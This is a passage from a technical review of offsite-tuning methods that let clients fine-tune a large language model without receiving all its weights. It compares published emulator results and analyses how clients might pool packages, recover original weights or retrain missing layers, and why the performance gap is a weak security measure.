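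The derivation has a weak step because Hᵢ describes the gradient of the frozen layer's own weights, while the client needs only the adapter's gradient. Yao and colleagues argue from the chain rule that keeping each layer's gradient steady also steadies the adapter's, and say computing the effect on the adapter directly would take too much memory. The Taylor expansion is also doubtful for a change as large as deleting almost a third of an MLP. The researchers tested the loss estimate and found errors within 0.02, but they did so by adding random noise to the weights, which is a different kind of change from deletion.

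Their tests of λ on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, directly measure the effect of the loss-raising term. In attention, raising λ from zero to the default lowered the tuned emulator's accuracy from 29.2% to 27.0% and the plug-in model's from 31.6% to 30.8%, widening the gap from 2.4 to 3.8 points. Raising it in the MLP was a poor trade, because the gap grew only from 3.4 to 3.8 points while the plug-in model fell from 33.0% to 30.8%. Raising λ another tenfold made both models worse and shrank the gap to 1.8 points. Each question is worth 0.2 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

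GradOT's clearest advantage is speed. Preparing the OPT-1.3B emulator took about ten minutes, compared with five hours for ScaleOT and 60 hours for distillation. For LLaMA-7B, Yao and colleagues report a little over an hour and a half for GradOT and 57 hours for ScaleOT.

### The methods compared on OPT-1.3B

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eight benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues used, calculated from the individual scores in the three later papers. The untuned full model averages 42.5%, and full fine-tuning reaches 49.9%. The second column gives the emulator's parameter count as a share of the secret block's, calculated from each method's settings and excluding the harmonizers.

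| Emulator | Size relative to the secret block | Untuned emulator | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform layer-drop | 40% | 28.2 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.2 |
| Layer-drop with distillation | 40% | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 |
| CRaSh | 40% | 34.3 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT, attention at full rank | 70% | 41.2 | 47.1 | 50.3 | 3.2 |
| ScaleOT | about 56% | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.8 |
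| GradOT | 60% | 27.3 | 45.1 | 49.8 | 4.7 |

CRaSh's average score of 34.3 is probably too high. Five of the eight scores behind it are identical to those of the version without repeated layers, which averages 27.3, and the other three almost exactly match the full model's. This suggests a mistake in the original table.

With ScaleOT and GradOT, the plug-in model matches full fine-tuning, whereas with uniform layer-drop it falls more than three points short. Their emulators are also larger, so some of the improvement may come from releasing more of the model. Size cannot explain all of the improvement, since CRaSh gains almost two points at 40%, and Yao and colleagues report that a GradOT emulator with half of the parameters still matched full fine-tuning on OpenBookQA.

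All six tuned emulators beat the untuned full model on average. Yao and colleagues present GradOT's low untuned score as evidence of strong protection, but the client receives the emulator in order to tune it. Training only the four adapter layers raised the emulator's average score from 27.3% to 45.1%, above the untuned full model's 42.5%.

### Larger models

The pattern continues at about 7 billion parameters. These models were not fully fine-tuned in the papers, so the best available reference is the untuned full model, which averages 48.5% for OPT-6.7B and 49.8% for LLaMA-7B.

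| Model and emulator | Tuned emulator | Plug-in model | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, uniform layer-drop | 35.6 | 53.0 | 17.4 |
| OPT-6.7B, CRaSh | 48.2 | 55.5 | 7.2 |
| OPT-6.7B, ScaleOT | 50.3 | 55.5 | 5.2 |
| OPT-6.7B, GradOT | 50.2 | 55.4 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, uniform layer-drop | not given | 55.3 | not given |
| LLaMA-7B, CRaSh | 48.9 | 57.1 | 8.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, ScaleOT | 49.8 | 58.2 | 8.5 |
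| LLaMA-7B, GradOT | 52.1 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

On OPT-6.7B, the newer methods improved the plug-in model by about 2.5 points and the tuned emulator by 13 to 15. By the field's own measure, this leaves the provider much worse off than uniform layer-drop does. The 35.6% figure may understate what layer-drop can do, since it reached 43.2% on the much smaller OPT-1.3B, but the emulator would still gain more than the plug-in model even if that figure were substantially higher.

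GradOT's lead over layer-drop on LLaMA-7B is also smaller than the 4.1 points that Yao and colleagues report. They and *ScaleOT* both list layer-drop's SciQ score as 83.5%, but Zhang and colleagues reported 93.5%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, and correcting it reduces the lead to 2.8 points.

The most worrying result for a provider is that GradOT's tuned emulator averages 52.1% on LLaMA-7B, against 49.8% for the provider's untuned full model. That lead depends on WebQuestions, where the emulator scores 29.6% and the untuned model scores 0.0%, most likely because it doesn't phrase its answers in the expected form. Over the other seven benchmarks, the emulator averages 55.3% and the untuned model 56.9%. The emulator still scores higher on three of those seven, which matters because a client needs it to be good at only one task.

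On other tasks, compression considerably lowers the emulator's accuracy. On HellaSwag, for example, the tuned emulator scored 49.4%, compared with 56.4% for the untuned full model and 57.9% for the plug-in model. A client with a task like that would have good reason to return the adapter. With LLaMA-13B, GradOT's tuned emulator again beat the untuned full model on two of four benchmarks and fell below it on the other two.

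### LLEOT: a fixed margin between two loss surfaces

Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, object that earlier emulators retain substantial ability, which a client could misuse. Their method, Loss Landscape Elevation, holds the emulator's loss a fixed margin above the original model's. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as a height for each setting of the trainable weights, and the method aims to raise this surface without changing its shape.

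Let θ be the adapter's weights, L the loss with the original secret block in place, and L\* the loss with the emulator. If

L\*(θ) = L(θ) + c

for every θ, the constant c disappears when we take the gradient, so ∇L\*(θ) = ∇L(θ). The client's training then follows the same path as it would with the real block. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the emulator's perplexity is eᶜ times the original's. With c = 2.3, an original perplexity of 15 becomes about 150, and the gradients are identical.

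GradOT, by contrast, computes its score once, from the derivatives at the original weights, and training the adapter can then close much of the gap. If a margin held over the whole surface, the emulator would still be worse than the plug-in model by the same factor after tuning.

In practice the margin will hold only approximately, and two surfaces can be almost exactly c apart in height while one is smooth and the other has small ripples with steep sides. Equal heights therefore do not guarantee equal slopes. If the margin is within ε of c throughout a region, and the slope of the difference between the surfaces changes at a rate of at most K, then calculus limits the mismatch between the gradients, away from the region's edge, to

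‖∇L\*(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖ ≤ 2√(Kε)

A small error in the margin can therefore cause a much larger error in the gradient. With K = 1, an error of 0.01 in height allows an error of up to 0.2 in slope. The margin must also hold on the client's private examples, which the provider cannot see.

Zhong and colleagues prove that their method raises perplexity and keeps the gradients aligned, and report strong adapter performance in experiments. But a model with high perplexity can still be useful. For example, a provider could multiply all of the model's next-token probabilities by 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.9 evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A correct token with probability 0.6 would then have about 0.06, so the loss would rise by 2.3, and the gradient would barely change. But the ranking of the tokens would be unchanged, so a client that always picks the most likely token would get the original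 model's answers. This design is deliberately bad and isn't LLEOT's, but it also raises perplexity and keeps the gradients aligned for tokens that the model considers reasonably likely. A provider should therefore check the emulator's accuracy as well as its perplexity.

### What correct gradients give away

Conversely, if an emulator gives exactly the right adapter gradient on an example for every setting of the adapter, its loss on that example must equal the original model's loss plus a constant, because two functions with the same slope everywhere can differ only by a constant. The provider can choose a different constant for each example, which is enough to make the emulator's answers bad. But the loss still changes with the adapter exactly as it does in the original model, and the client can observe those changes on any text it likes.

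Real emulators give only approximate gradients, which leaves more room for distortion. Xiao and colleagues already warned that an emulator must not be too precise, and the results above show how hard this is to achieve. Weakening the attention was the most successful way to keep the gradients useful while making the emulator's answers worse, but it still lowered the plug-in model's score by several points on LLaMA-7B.

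A provider could use a less accurate emulator if the adapter were corrected afterwards. *EMLoC* (2025), which uses emulators to save memory rather than to protect weights, trains LoRA matrices on a compressed model and then corrects them for the original. If a layer's weights are W in the original and W\* in the emulator, the LoRA output is added to xW\* during training but to xW afterwards. The correction adds back the difference between the two for the directions of x that the LoRA matrices respond to. Computing it requires W, which in offsite-tuning only the provider has. The correction would help only if the client trained LoRA matrices on the compressed layers, because the usual adapter layers are identical in both models and need no correction.

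All of the emulator scores above come from clients that kept the emulator's own weights frozen, but nothing forces a client to do so. A client can compute the gradient for the emulator's weights as easily as for the adapter's, and can then reduce the emulator's raised loss by ordinary training. Preserving the adapter gradient does not prevent this.

How much performance such a client could recover depends on how the provider raised the loss. If the provider deleted channels or whole layers, the client would have to train replacements, and retraining the remaining weights may not be enough. If the provider only changed the values of weights that are still present, further training may reverse the changes.

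ScaleOT's harmonizers suggest that replacement layers can be small and simple to train. They make up 1% to 2% of the model's parameters, and the provider trains them on public text with the usual next-token loss, not to imitate the layers they replace. With harmonizers in place of six of OPT-1.3B's 24 layers and the attention left at full rank, the untuned emulator averaged 41.2%, close to the full model's 42.5%. A client that received the other 18 layers could train similar modules itself, but they might not work quite as well, because the provider used the six missing layers in some of its training mixtures and the client wouldn't have them.

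When Zhong and colleagues summarise their results, they claim that LLEOT effectively mitigates misuse of the emulator but do not mention a client that retrains it. They prove two properties of the emulator as the provider sends it: high perplexity and aligned gradients. To show that the margin holds against a client that does not follow the protocol, a test would have to let the client train every weight it holds, on public text as well as its own data, and compare the result with an open model of the same size trained in the same way.

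## Many clients and repeated rounds

A single hospital may have too few cases of a rare disease to tune a model well, even if ten hospitals together have enough. If the hospitals use federated learning but train against an emulator, the provider can average their results without releasing the secret block. But the provider then sends material to many clients, often in many rounds, and the clients may be able to combine what they receive.

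### FedBiOT: realigning the emulator in every round

*FedBiOT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tuned the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B in this way. Its adapter is a set of LoRA matrices on the model's last two or four layers. All the earlier layers form the secret block, from which the provider drops layers uniformly to make the emulator. Because the whole adapter is at the output end, no gradient has to pass back through the emulator. This roughly halved the client's computation compared with training layers at both ends.

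The provider first aligns the emulator with the secret block for 500 steps on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers. Each of the 500 rounds then has four steps.

1. The provider realigns the emulator for ten more steps. It changes only LoRA matrices attached to the emulator's layers, to reduce

   ‖E\*(x) − E(x)‖² + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p\*(x))

   on the public data. The first term compares the hidden states that leave the emulator E\* and the secret block E. The second compares the next-token probabilities of the full model, p, with those of the emulator version, p\*. KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ, and λ sets how much it counts.
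2. The provider sends every client the current LoRA matrices of both the adapter and the emulator.
3. Each client m freezes the emulator and trains the adapter for 30 steps, to reduce

   Fₘ(a) + (ε/2) · ‖a − aₜ‖²

   where Fₘ is the average loss on its own examples, a is the change that the adapter makes to the weights, and aₜ is that change at the start of the round. The second term keeps the adapter close to the version for which the provider aligned the emulator.
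4. The clients return their adapters, and the provider averages them, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples.

After the last round, the provider attaches the averaged adapter to the original block. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM-8K, a test of 1,319 school math problems. The training data is split evenly among three clients, except in the offsite-tuning row, where a single client has all of it. FedOT is an earlier federated version of offsite-tuning. The untuned full model scores 13.4%.

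| Method | Tuned emulator, 20% of layers dropped | Plug-in model, 20% dropped | Tuned emulator, 50% dropped | Plug-in model, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | 3.0 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| FedOT | 2.4 | 10.2 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| FedBiOT, two-layer adapter | 3.7 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| FedBiOT, four-layer adapter | 3.4 | 15.2 | 1.8 | 14.0 |

Offsite-tuning and FedOT made the model worse than before tuning, and so did FedBiOT with half the layers dropped and a two-layer adapter. FedBiOT's best result was a gain of 24 problems out of 1,319. It also did better than the other two methods on code, where nine clients each held examples in a different programming language. With 20% of the layers dropped, it solved 12.9% of Java problems at the first attempt, compared with 6.3% for FedOT. Wu and colleagues give no code score for the untuned model, so it is unclear how much of this came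 from tuning.

In FedBiOT the public data changes only the emulator, so any gain in the plug-in model has to come through the clients' training. In FedSP, an earlier method, gains could also come from the server, which tuned the full model on labelled examples resembling the clients' own. *Promoting Data and Model Privacy in Federated Learning through Quantized LoRA* (Zhu, Lv and colleagues, 2024) tested FedSP with either the client training or the server training removed, using BLEU, which scores the overlap between generated and reference text from 0 to 100. The complete method scored 26.4 and the version without server training 0.1. The version without client training scored 29.6, so the clients' training had made the model worse.

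Repeated realignment does not give clients the missing layers, since the provider drops the same ones throughout. But it trains the emulator for about 5,500 steps to behave like the secret block, which could help functional extraction. It hardly helped on mathematics, where an emulator with 20% of the layers dropped scored 2.1% before any training and no tuned emulator scored above 3.7%.

The remaining layers may be less well hidden than Wu and colleagues suggest. They say that clients see only the adapter's layers in original form, because alignment has altered the rest. But the emulator's LoRA matrices are sent separately from the weights they modify, so a client can leave them off. If the provider also used LoRA matrices for the first 500 steps, the layers underneath are exact originals. With a two-layer adapter and 20% of the layers dropped, the client would then hold 26 of the 32 original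 layers. To prevent this, the provider has to change the weights themselves before sending them.

### FedProxy: training half the model

*FedProxy* drops the division into emulator and adapter. The provider cuts its model down to a smaller one, the proxy, and the clients train all of the proxy's layers with LoRA. To choose the layers, the provider runs public text through the full model and computes for each layer

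1 − average cosine similarity of its input and output hidden states

A layer with a low score barely turns the hidden state, and the provider deletes the lowest-scoring layers until the proxy is small enough.

After each round, the provider compares the clients' changes. It trims changes from clients that disagree with the rest and counts changes from those that agree more heavily. For each weight in the model, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately. If one total clearly outweighs the other, the provider averages only the changes in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves the weight as it was. After the last round, it copies the tuned proxy layers over the same layers of the full model, which needs no further training.

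The table gives average accuracy in percent on four question-answering tasks and on four tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. Four clients each held part of the same dataset, and every reduced model had half of its layers removed. Centralized fine-tuning means tuning the full model on all the data in one place.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, questions | LLaMA-2-7B, GLUE | Mistral-7B, questions | Mistral-7B, GLUE |
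|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned full model | 46.0 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| Offsite-tuning | 47.0 | 55.4 | 61.3 | 75.2 |
| FedOT | 47.7 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| FedBiOT | 46.4 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 74.1 |
| FedProxy, plug-in model | 59.4 | 80.4 | 66.9 | 84.5 |
| FedProxy, tuned proxy alone | 42.6 | 86.0 | 47.1 | 85.6 |
| Centralized fine-tuning | 65.9 | 88.6 | 69.4 | 90.7 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, centralized fine-tuning gained about 20 points on the questions, FedProxy gained 13, and the best emulator method gained less than two. The emulator methods in this comparison all rely on uniform layer-drop, so the results are little evidence about CRaSh, ScaleOT or GradOT, which came close to full fine-tuning on other benchmarks. They do count against FedBiOT, whose lead over FedOT on question answering disappeared when another group ran the test.

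The merging procedure accounts for little of FedProxy's advantage. In a harder test, where eight clients each had a different task, plain averaging scored 68.1% overall on LLaMA-2-7B and the full procedure scored 69.8%. Training more weights doesn't explain the advantage either. With the data split evenly, having FedOT's clients train the emulator as well as the adapter raised the overall score on LLaMA-2-7B only from 53.0% to 53.1%, while FedProxy scored 69.9%. *FedProxy* attributes the difference to tuning the proxy as one model instead of as a separate adapter and emulator.

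The better results come with greater exposure of the provider's model. The proxy is built from the model's own layers, so at 50% compression every client receives exact copies of half of them. *FedProxy* argues that the risk is limited because the untuned proxy is weak, at 37.3% overall against 50.5% for the untuned full model. But the client keeps the tuned proxy, which scores 64.3%. On GLUE it beats the plug-in model for both LLaMA and Mistral, so a client with similar tasks has no reason to go back to the provider. The provider is better protected on question-answering tasks, where the tuned proxy scores below the untuned full model. *FedProxy* claims only to reduce direct exposure of the model and offers no formal guarantee.

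### Two emulators can complete each other

In all these methods, the provider omits the same layers for every client. Omitting different layers for different clients could expose the whole model. Xiao and colleagues' OPT-6.7B package contained the four outer layers and 18 of the 28 middle ones. If the positions of the kept layers are rounded down, the emulator omits middle layers 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16, 18, 21, 24 and 26. If a second client's emulator kept those ten, the two clients would together have an exact copy of every layer, without an attack or any training.

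They would have to put the layers in order, which is easy. Say the second emulator consists of those ten and layers 0, 4, 7, 12, 15, 20, 23 and 27. The clients can recognise these eight because their weights are identical in both packages. Each package also lists its layers in the original sequence, so only 2,592 orders are possible. A wrong order should predict text worse than the right one, so the clients could test the possible orders on a few pages and keep the one that predicts them best.

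This is a deduction from how layer-drop works, and pooled or successive emulators appear to be untested in published experiments. But it needs no unusual assumptions, and the second emulator need not be such a perfect match:

- If the provider rounded to the nearest whole number for one client and down for the other, only layers 18 and 26 would stay secret.
- If it gave a client with less memory an evenly spaced emulator of 14 layers, rounding down both times, only layers 5, 13, 21 and 26 would.
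- If it drew 18 of the 28 layers at random for each client, two clients would lack 3.6 layers on average, and three clients 1.3.

A single customer that tunes the model twice, or opens a second account, is in the same position as two clients. GradOT's emulators have a similar weakness, because the channels they keep have their original weights. The provider uses a sample of public examples to choose which channels to delete, so an emulator made with a new sample could include some channels that the first one lacked.

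*Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents FedQSN, a method designed with such coalitions in mind. The server blanks out randomly chosen columns in each weight matrix, the same ones for every client in every round. It then blanks out further random columns, chosen separately for each client and round, and reduces the remaining weights to a few bits each. On four text-generation datasets, the server's model averaged 33.9 BLEU, compared with 25.2 for the clients' version and 35.0 for ordinary federated learning.

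Those scores describe clients that do not combine what they receive. If both masks cover 10%, a client is missing 19% of the columns after one round, 10.9% after two and 10.1% after three. The changing masks therefore add almost no protection after a few rounds, even against one client acting alone. The lasting protection comes from the rounding and the 10% of columns that the server hides from every client.

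### Recovering weights from several tuned versions

A provider might try to disguise the layers that it does release, by merging a different LoRA update into them for each client. Experiments on a closely related problem suggest that this would fail. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, start from several tuned versions of one model, each with its LoRA matrices already merged in, and recover the original. For one weight matrix the versions are

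Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the original and Mᵢ is an unknown matrix of low rank. Two versions are not enough. Subtracting one from the other removes W and leaves M₁ − M₂, which can split into two low-rank parts in many ways. With more versions the attack, called Spectral DeTuning, proceeds as follows:

1. Take the average of all the versions as a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each version, and keep only the r largest singular terms of the difference, where r is the LoRA rank. This estimates Mᵢ.
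3. Subtract each estimated Mᵢ from its version, and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attack uses no data and doesn't run the model. An attacker who doesn't know r can work it out from the ranks of the differences between versions. Five versions were enough to recover the original weights of an image classifier, and five adapters that strangers had posted online were enough for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mistral-7B took 12 versions after ordinary instruction tuning and eight after a further stage of preference training. Weights in the instruction-tuned versions typically differed from the originals by about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Using all 12 versions, the attack reduced that error to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

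Higher ranks make the attack harder. In one series on the image classifier, the squared error rose from around 10⁻¹³ at rank 16 to around 10⁻⁵ at rank 32, where the attack practically failed. Horwitz and colleagues expect later methods to need fewer versions.

For emulators, the attack can recover only layers that the clients receive in some form. It also cannot reliably separate W from W + C if every Mᵢ contains the same low-rank part C, because both fit the evidence about equally well. Successive rounds of FedBiOT, with the LoRA matrices merged in, would probably share much of their change, so they might reveal less than emulators that the provider had aligned separately for different clients.

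*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later defence consistent with this reasoning. It removes the four largest singular terms from each weight matrix before release, moves them into the adapters, and keeps the key part of each adapter in secure hardware. In tests on Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning stayed far from the original weights however many adapters the attacker collected, probably because every version lacks nearly the same component. Two variants, which hid a random component or one taken from the adapter alone, did not stop the attack. Retraining was a better attack. With 100,000 examples, it raised the released model's score for matching images to captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original.

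The provider should choose the omitted layers once for each model and leave them out of every package, whatever the client, task or round. Later clients then receive no original layers that the first client did not already have, whereas a varied or refreshed emulator may expose more. If a client needs a smaller emulator, the provider should remove layers from the existing one instead of choosing a newly spaced set. The adapter must not include any omitted layers, because clients receive exact copies of its layers. The provider should also keep the same choice after a minor update to the model, since old and new layers would probably still work together.

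## Rebuilding the missing layers from an emulator

Even if the provider follows that rule and keeps the ten layers missing from the OPT-6.7B package out of every later package, a client can still try to train replacements for them on its own computers, without the provider's help or knowledge.

Nobody appears to have published an attack that rebuilds the missing layers from an offsite-tuning emulator. Xiao and colleagues left the question open in 2023. Shi, Ouyang and Wang warned in *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) that an emulator leaks information about the original model, but they also left measuring the risk to later work. Yao and colleagues compared the scores of emulators and plug-in models in their main experiments and did not attempt a reconstruction. The best available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers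 retrained damaged or incomplete models for other reasons.

### What a client could hope to recover

A client almost certainly cannot recover the original weights of the deleted layers. The package doesn't contain them, and many different sets of weights would fill the gaps about equally well, so a client that trained replacements could not tell whether they matched the originals. Exact extraction would require outputs computed with the real layers, such as hidden states or answers from the full model.

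Copying the provider's mistakes is nearly as difficult. A model with rebuilt layers would probably make some of the same errors as the original, because the two share 22 layers, but its training would not push it towards the rest. A client that has only an emulator can realistically aim only to match the original's performance on the task.

Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of learning methods including gradient descent, the number of examples needed to imitate a random network grows exponentially with its depth. The proof doesn't rule out rebuilding the missing layers, because a trained model isn't random and the client already has working layers on both sides of every gap.

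### Recovery after layers are deleted

Engineers who delete layers to make a model faster often train the remaining ones to recover lost accuracy. Providers do the same when they distill an emulator. For OPT-1.3B, whose emulator lacks half of the model's layers, distillation on a thirtieth of the Pile raised the untuned emulator's average accuracy from 28.2% to 39.2%. The full model averages 42.5%, so distillation recovered 77% of the lost accuracy without adding any layers.

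The recovery reached about 90% on SciQ and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, but only 56% on HellaSwag and 28% on WebQuestions. The WebQuestions figure is the least reliable because the untuned full model scores only 4.6% on that test.

Here the original model acted as the teacher, and its secret block supplied a target of 2,048 numbers for every token. A client with just the emulator must train on ordinary text, where the only target is the next token.

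There is less evidence on recovery without the original model as a teacher. The harmonizers in *ScaleOT* are one example, but the provider had the missing layers when it trained them. Xiao and colleagues' WikiText results for their two largest models are closer to the client's situation. In those tests, the client trained only the four outer layers, on about two million words. The table shows how much higher the emulator's perplexity was than that of the model with the original block, before and after tuning.

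| Model | Layers deleted | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10 of 32 | 1.85 times as high | 1.25 times as high |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 14 of 30 | 5.12 times as high | 1.54 times as high |

So a little training on ordinary text closed much of the gap, even with the middle layers frozen. The figures after tuning somewhat overstate the emulator's relative performance because they compare it with the plug-in model, whose outer layers the client had trained to suit the emulator. A full model tuned directly would probably do better.

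Predicting text well also doesn't guarantee success at other tasks. When the client tuned the OPT-6.7B emulator on HellaSwag instead, its score did not improve. Neither experiment let the client train the remaining middle layers or put new ones into the gaps, so a client who did either could probably recover more.

### Keeping the known layers and learning the rest

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, studied an attacker who knows some layers of an image classifier and has to learn the others. The attacker has physical access to a device that runs the secret model and infers the weights from its power consumption, starting with the layer nearest the input. The researchers simulated these measurements, mostly without noise. The attack became much harder with depth. It produced a working copy of an 11-layer network, but 200,000 measurements were not enough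 for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract.

They then tested whether a partial recovery was useful. They kept the layers they had recovered, gave the others new starting values and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled images. For all three networks they tried, recovering more layers substantially reduced the number of images needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Copies with more recovered layers were also better for designing altered images that fool the original, which suggests that these copies resembled it in more than accuracy.

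These classifiers had at most about 11 million weights, and the unknown layers were all at the output end. A client with a layer-dropped emulator is better placed in some respects:

- It receives exact weights from the provider, so it can skip the most difficult part of the power attack.
- Each gap is only one layer deep in the OPT-6.7B package, with exact layers on both sides.
- It doesn't have to start from random values. A new layer whose correction to the hidden state starts at zero leaves the emulator working as before, and training can improve it from there. The client could also start from a copy of a neighbouring layer, as in CRaSh.

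A copy can also work well without the right weights. Qaiss and colleagues matched the accuracy of their smallest network with about 5,000 measurements, but some weights were still wrong even with 150,000. Jagielski and colleagues report that combining direct weight recovery with learning made their copies more accurate and more faithful to the original. But their direct method works on two-layer networks and needs the original model's outputs, which a client does not get from an emulator.

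Emulators from ScaleOT and GradOT pose a different problem, because they retain many of the original weights in altered form. In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) repaired a model whose weights had been accidentally damaged. They used an air duster to cool the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, to about −30 °C, which preserved the data long enough after a power cut for them to copy the model. The copy had an error rate of 0.04% and lost at most 0.5% of its accuracy. At the higher error rates reported in earlier work, the loss reached 70%, and distillation reduced it to under 10% without the original training data. This is only loosely comparable, since random errors differ from deliberate compression, and distillation requires a teacher model.

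### A weak release can recover quickly

Shi and colleagues suggest that an emulator with a low score may hold less knowledge, and so be harder to use for reverse-engineering the original. That is plausible, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows why a provider cannot rely on it. The paper examines whether successfully removing a harmful ability from an open model guarantees that an attacker will need many training steps to restore it.

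They prove that it does not. In their most extreme example, the model's output contains no information about the right answer, yet a single training step restores the ability. A model with one weight shows how this can happen. Suppose that an earlier layer computes a feature φ, which is always +1 or −1 and equals the right answer y. The model's output is wφ, and the developer has set w to zero, so that the output is zero for every input. The loss and its gradient are

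ℓ = ½(wφ − y)²

∂ℓ/∂w = (wφ − y)φ = w − 1

At w = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step of size 1 moves w to 1. Every answer is then correct, because the feature behind the useless output was intact.

Rosati and colleagues designed their example to make recovery easy. It requires learning only one weight, while replacing a transformer layer requires learning about 200 million. The example proves that a low score cannot guarantee slow recovery, but it isn't evidence that emulators recover quickly. Still, a layer-dropped emulator contains many intact layers, and their features may be just as useful to a client that retrains it.

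The researchers also changed how quickly a model recovers, while keeping its answers the same, by rescaling its attention weights. Attention multiplies the results of two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, so multiplying the query weights by a number α and dividing the key weights by α leaves every product the same. But gradient descent takes different steps because the weights have a different scale.

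Rosati and colleagues tried this on two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of them trained on data filtered to exclude harmful material. They retrained both on questions about hazardous biology. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly in its original form and 69.3% with α = 8. The unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Most of the filtered model's apparent resistance therefore disappeared after a change that takes one pass over the weights. The percentages are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of two to five points.

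An emulator's untuned score also stays the same under this rescaling, although the speed of recovery can change. The score is therefore a poor measure of resistance to retraining, as is the raised perplexity that Zhong and colleagues use in LLEOT.

### The cost of filling ten gaps

We can estimate the cost of refilling the OPT-6.7B emulator by counting arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per weight and token: two for the forward pass, two to send the gradient back through the layer, and two to compute the gradient for the layer's own weights. Let w be the number of weights in one layer, about 200 million, and D the number of tokens used in pretraining, the model's original training. Pretraining all 32 layers then costs

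6 × 32 × wD = 192wD

Now suppose that the client puts ten new layers into the gaps, freezes the other 22 and trains on T tokens. The forward pass still runs through all 32 layers. The gradient has to travel from the output back to the earliest gap. If the provider rounded to the nearest whole number, that gap is the model's fourth layer, so the gradient passes through 29 layers. Only the ten new layers need gradients for their own weights. The cost is

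(2 × 32 + 2 × 29 + 2 × 10) × wT = 142wT

which is 0.74 × T/D of the pretraining cost. Freezing the known layers therefore saves only about a quarter of the computation per token. The attack is cheap only if the client needs far fewer tokens than the provider did.

The table assumes pretraining used 300 billion tokens and one graphics card sustains 200 trillion operations per second. It leaves out any failed attempts and some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another in attention.

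| Tokens the client trains on | Share of pretraining computation | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.25% | 40 hours |
| 10 billion | 2.5% | 400 hours |
| 100 billion | 25% | 4,000 hours |

The number of tokens needed is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Xiao and colleagues distilled the OPT-1.3B emulator on about 10 billion tokens, assuming the whole Pile contains about 300 billion. They had the original model as a teacher. A client would not, so it might need several times as many tokens, or its scores might stop improving before they reach the original's.

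Eight cards would process 10 billion tokens in about two days. At an assumed price of $2 per card-hour, that would cost about $800. Many companies could afford even ten times as much, so the cost of computation alone does little to protect a model of this size.

For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, rebuilding the missing layers with 10 billion tokens would take about 0.05% of the pretraining compute. But layers that have had so much training may be harder to replace. The provider may also have trained them on data the client cannot get, and training on public text would not restore what they learned from that data.

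### Why the performance gap is not a security measure

The performance gap assumes an honest client. An attacker can do everything that client does and more, so its best result on the client's task is at least as good, which means that

plug-in score − best attack score ≤ performance gap

The gap is an upper bound on the provider's lead over an attacker, but a security metric should give a lower bound. With a gap of 17 points, the true lead could be anywhere from zero to 17 points.

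The gap also depends heavily on the benchmark. In one test, Yao and colleagues compressed the attention matrices without using GradOT's score to choose what to keep. The emulator's gap was 4.2 points on SciQ and 4.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but −0.2 on OpenBookQA. A provider would therefore judge the same package safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it used.

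Shi and colleagues instead measure the provider's exposure by counting the layers it shares. In their version of offsite-tuning for OPT-6.7B, the client receives 20 of the 32 layers, six for the adapter and 14 for the emulator. This count better reflects how much of the original model the provider has released, but it doesn't measure how hard the other 12 layers would be to replace.

The best argument for using the performance gap is that it measures the client's incentive to return the adapter. *ScaleOT* calls the gap the key factor in protecting the model, because it encourages clients to use the provider's full version. Most clients are not attackers, and a hospital that wants a good model for its notes will probably return the adapter if that gets it a better model than the emulator. Hiring engineers to retrain the emulator might cost more than paying the provider.

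This is a reasonable account of an ordinary client, but the gap between the emulator and the plug-in model does not reflect the client's option to tune an open model on its own computers. If that open model matched the plug-in model, the client would have no reason to return, even if the gap were wide.

The incentive also does not protect the provider from an unusual client. If one client rebuilds the missing layers and posts the result online, the others can download it without technical skill or effort. The provider's security therefore depends on the most capable client that receives the package, whereas the gap describes a typical client.

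### What a proper test would fix

A security test should let the attacker do its best within stated limits on data, computation and access to other models.

The researchers should specify how much public text and how many private examples the attacker has. They should also state whether the attacker can see anything the real block computes, because it could train a copy to match those outputs. In one of Shi and colleagues' designs, for instance, the client trains with an emulator but later sends hidden states to the real block whenever it uses the tuned model. Researchers should test attacks that use the block's replies separately from attacks that use only the emulator.

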